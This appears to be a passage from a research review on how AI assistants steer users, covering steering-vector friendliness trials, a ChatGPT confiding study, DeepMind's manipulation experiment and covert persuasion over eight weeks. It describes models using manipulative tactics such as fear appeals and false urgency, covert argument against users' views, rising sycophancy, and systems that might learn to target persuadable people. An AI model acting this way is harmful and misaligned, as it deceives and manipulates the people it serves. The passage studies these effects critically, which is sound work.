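Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model from the inside. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal activity as it runs. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with learned steering. The adjustment is

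$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

where h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the vector and λ is the dose. The researchers fitted v to pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. At λ = 1 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted like a friend, with jokes, displays of emotion and claims to have lived through things. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The other doses were −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

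Instructing the model to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it with a vector, but participants could have talked the model out of following the instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the model with the vector shifted by less than 0.25 points. However, the vector also changed the model's sycophancy, which rose on a standard test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some effects attributed to friendliness may be effects of sycophancy.

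In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, either emotional or political topics, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them returned about a month later.

The main comparison was between the two friendly doses and the two distant ones. These were the differences over the month of repeated use, or at its end:

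| Outcome | Friendly minus distant |
|---|---|
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Finding the model engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
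| Finding the model helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

All but the last two outcomes use scales from 0 to 100. Every participant talked to some version of the model, so the zero for emotional health means that friendly and distant versions had similar effects, and does not show that a month of use had no effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

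People found the model most engaging, felt most attached to it and had the strongest intention to seek AI companionship when the dose of friendliness was about λ = 0.5. They found the full dose off-putting. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a dose of 0.28. Training that rewarded these reactions would therefore probably make such a model somewhat friendlier, but not as friendly as possible.

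The appeal of the friendly versions also faded, from 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session to only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about the conversations ending, especially those with friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends as people wanting the model more while liking it less, as can happen with addictive habits. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, which may explain part of it.

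They also sorted individuals by whether their liking and sadness rose or fell. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, about one more showed rising sadness and falling liking. Tiny and large changes count equally here, so this figure is weak evidence of how many people became dependent.

A single session had no detectable effect a month later on intentions to seek companionship or on beliefs about whether AI is conscious. This result does not establish that only repeated use changes people, because the single-session group answered after a month away from the model, while the others answered straight after their last conversation. Effects that are present on the last day of a month of use might also disappear a month later. In addition, the researchers did not assign people at random to one session or many.

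Nobody trained the model on these people's reactions, so this was not learned steering, but the experiment does show an incentive for it. People rated friendlier replies higher, particularly in the first session, and developers usually train on that kind of feedback. A company that rewarded its model for how much people missed it would create an incentive that grew over the weeks.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

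A commercial assistant can also change whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The model was GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned people to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and to text or one of two voices. Before and after, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both AI and people, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

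| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a person, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Compared with non-personal conversations with ChatGPT, personal ones raised the share choosing AI by 12.8 percentage points and lowered the share choosing a person by 8.8 points. Averaged over all topics, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, but everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much of that rise would have happened without it.

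The groups also differed before the first conversation. In the personal group, 31.6% already chose AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If each group had about 327 people, a third of those analysed, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. Selective dropout may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after excluding people who, for example, missed surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot could have left the personal group in larger numbers. The analysis adjusts for each person's initial choice, but it can't adjust for everything that affected who stayed.

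The same paper reports two experiments in which each participant had one five-minute conversation. People recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again.

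The counts in the paper suggest that most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. Among people assigned to a person, the share preferring AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Among those assigned to an AI, it started at 67.7% and barely rose. The two questions were worded slightly differently, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so it is hard to say how much either experience changed people.

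In the month-long trial, people whose conversations contained more messages validating their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. This could mean that validation led people to choose AI, or that people already inclined to confide in ChatGPT gave it more feelings to validate. The trial can show that the topic of conversation mattered, but because all the groups used the same model, it can't show whether GPT-4o's training had made it better at getting people to confide in it.

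### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Researchers can also change a model's instructions without changing the model itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, learned more about it, and then gave their view again.

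One group talked to a model instructed to promote one side using manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but instructed not to deceive. The comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side. The researchers then tested whether people would act on their views, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus payment.

Akbulut and colleagues measured *propensity*, how often the model tries to manipulate, separately from *efficacy*, how often people change their beliefs or actions. They measured propensity only for public policy, where another language model checked each reply for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave only the goal.

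In public policy, the extra manipulation had no detectable effect on people's views or actions, although both models changed beliefs more than the cards did. In finance, the instruction to manipulate led more people to strengthen a view they already held, but didn't significantly affect how many switched sides or invested their bonus. In health, it led more people to switch sides.

Results also varied by tactic. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may appeal to fear when somebody is already resisting. But they fit the main result, that counting manipulative replies is a poor way to measure influence. Training could make an assistant's language less manipulative while making the assistant better at influencing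 people.

The choice of comparison arm also affected the results. Because the cards were one-sided, the experiment measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not a model's total influence. In health, the cards took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. On this subject, people who talked to the model when it had no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing view than those who read the cards. The cards may have been good, or the model may have been dull, since participants found Gemini less engaging and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

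Results also differed between countries on every measure in all three subject areas, mostly between India and the other two countries. A company that tested an assistant only on Americans could be wrong about the assistant's effect elsewhere.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of DeepMind's participants had a single session and gave it their attention. In ordinary use, a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

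- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

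This is good evidence against a large average effect from this kind of covert persuasion, but it leaves a small effect uncertain. A trial would need about 13,600 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for comparing two groups. The three arms here had about 1,050 people each, if they were equal in size. Knowing people's initial views makes the estimate more precise, but probably not by enough to make up for the smaller sample.

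As with gameable users, a small average could hide a larger effect on a few people. If the policy came up in conversation for only one user in ten, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those users, nearly as large as the open conversation's, would give the same average of 0.034.

The open conversation may seem more persuasive than it was because it came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. When the researchers contacted the same people months later, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). In a separate experiment on charitable giving, they detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

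Neither experiment used a model that had learned from its users' reactions. The covert chatbot had a fixed target and did not raise the topic itself. A system trained on outcomes might learn to raise the topic, or to focus on the people it could influence, as the assistant trained by Williams and colleagues did.

### What makes long experiments difficult

Dropout can create an apparent effect where there is none. Imagine 100 people, half of whom would rate their trust in AI at 40 out of 100 and half at 60, whichever assistant they used, for an average of 50. If a pushy assistant drives away half of the less trusting people, the average among the remaining 75 is 53.3, although nobody has changed their mind. This 3.3-point difference is larger than the one Kirk and colleagues found for reliance. Their trial was less exposed to this problem, because 91% of those who began reached the last session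 and dropout did not differ between arms. The ChatGPT trial was much more exposed, because its analysis included only 39% of those who enrolled. Excluding people for using a chatbot too little adds to the problem if the treatment affects how much they use it.

Kirk and colleagues kept people in the study partly by paying them £12 an hour and a bonus for each completed week. Payment helps to deliver the planned dose, but it makes it hard to tell whether people would have come back every weekday without it. How often people return is one of the main things that steering might change, since a company may profit from more frequent use. Paid participants may also put up with an assistant that they would otherwise abandon.

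If a company updates its commercial model in the fourth week of an eight-week trial, everyone still taking part gets a mixture of two treatments. A comparison between random groups remains fair if they all receive the same update, but the result no longer describes either version alone. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running an open model themselves, but it was far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Freezing a model also stops it from learning from its users, so the trial can test only what it learned beforehand, not steering that develops as a company retrains on each month's feedback.

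Even a large trial can miss rare effects. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each dose, so about 800 used the two friendly doses. If a friendly model seriously harmed one user in a thousand, which would be a thousand people among a million users, there would be about a 45% chance of seeing no case among those 800. Slow effects are also hard to rule out, since the longest of these experiments lasted eight weeks and people may use an assistant for years.

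Enrolling more people for longer would help, but it would also expose more people to a system that researchers suspect of steering them. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in such experiments. They used invented supplements and small sums of money, then explained the deception and made participants pass a quiz on it. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, gave people a button for reporting harm and explained the purpose at the end. These precautions limit the stakes, so the results may not carry over to decisions about savings or marriage.

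Asking for consent can also change the result, because people who know that an assistant may try to influence them are likely to be on their guard. But hiding this means deceiving them for weeks. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum whose users had not agreed to take part. The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised, and the researchers stopped it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics the AI agents used.

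Tests most need to include people who may be much easier to steer than the average volunteer, such as those who are lonely, in debt or trying to stay off drugs. Exposing these people to steering is also the hardest to justify. Screening them out protects them during the trial, but they can still use the assistant once a company releases it.
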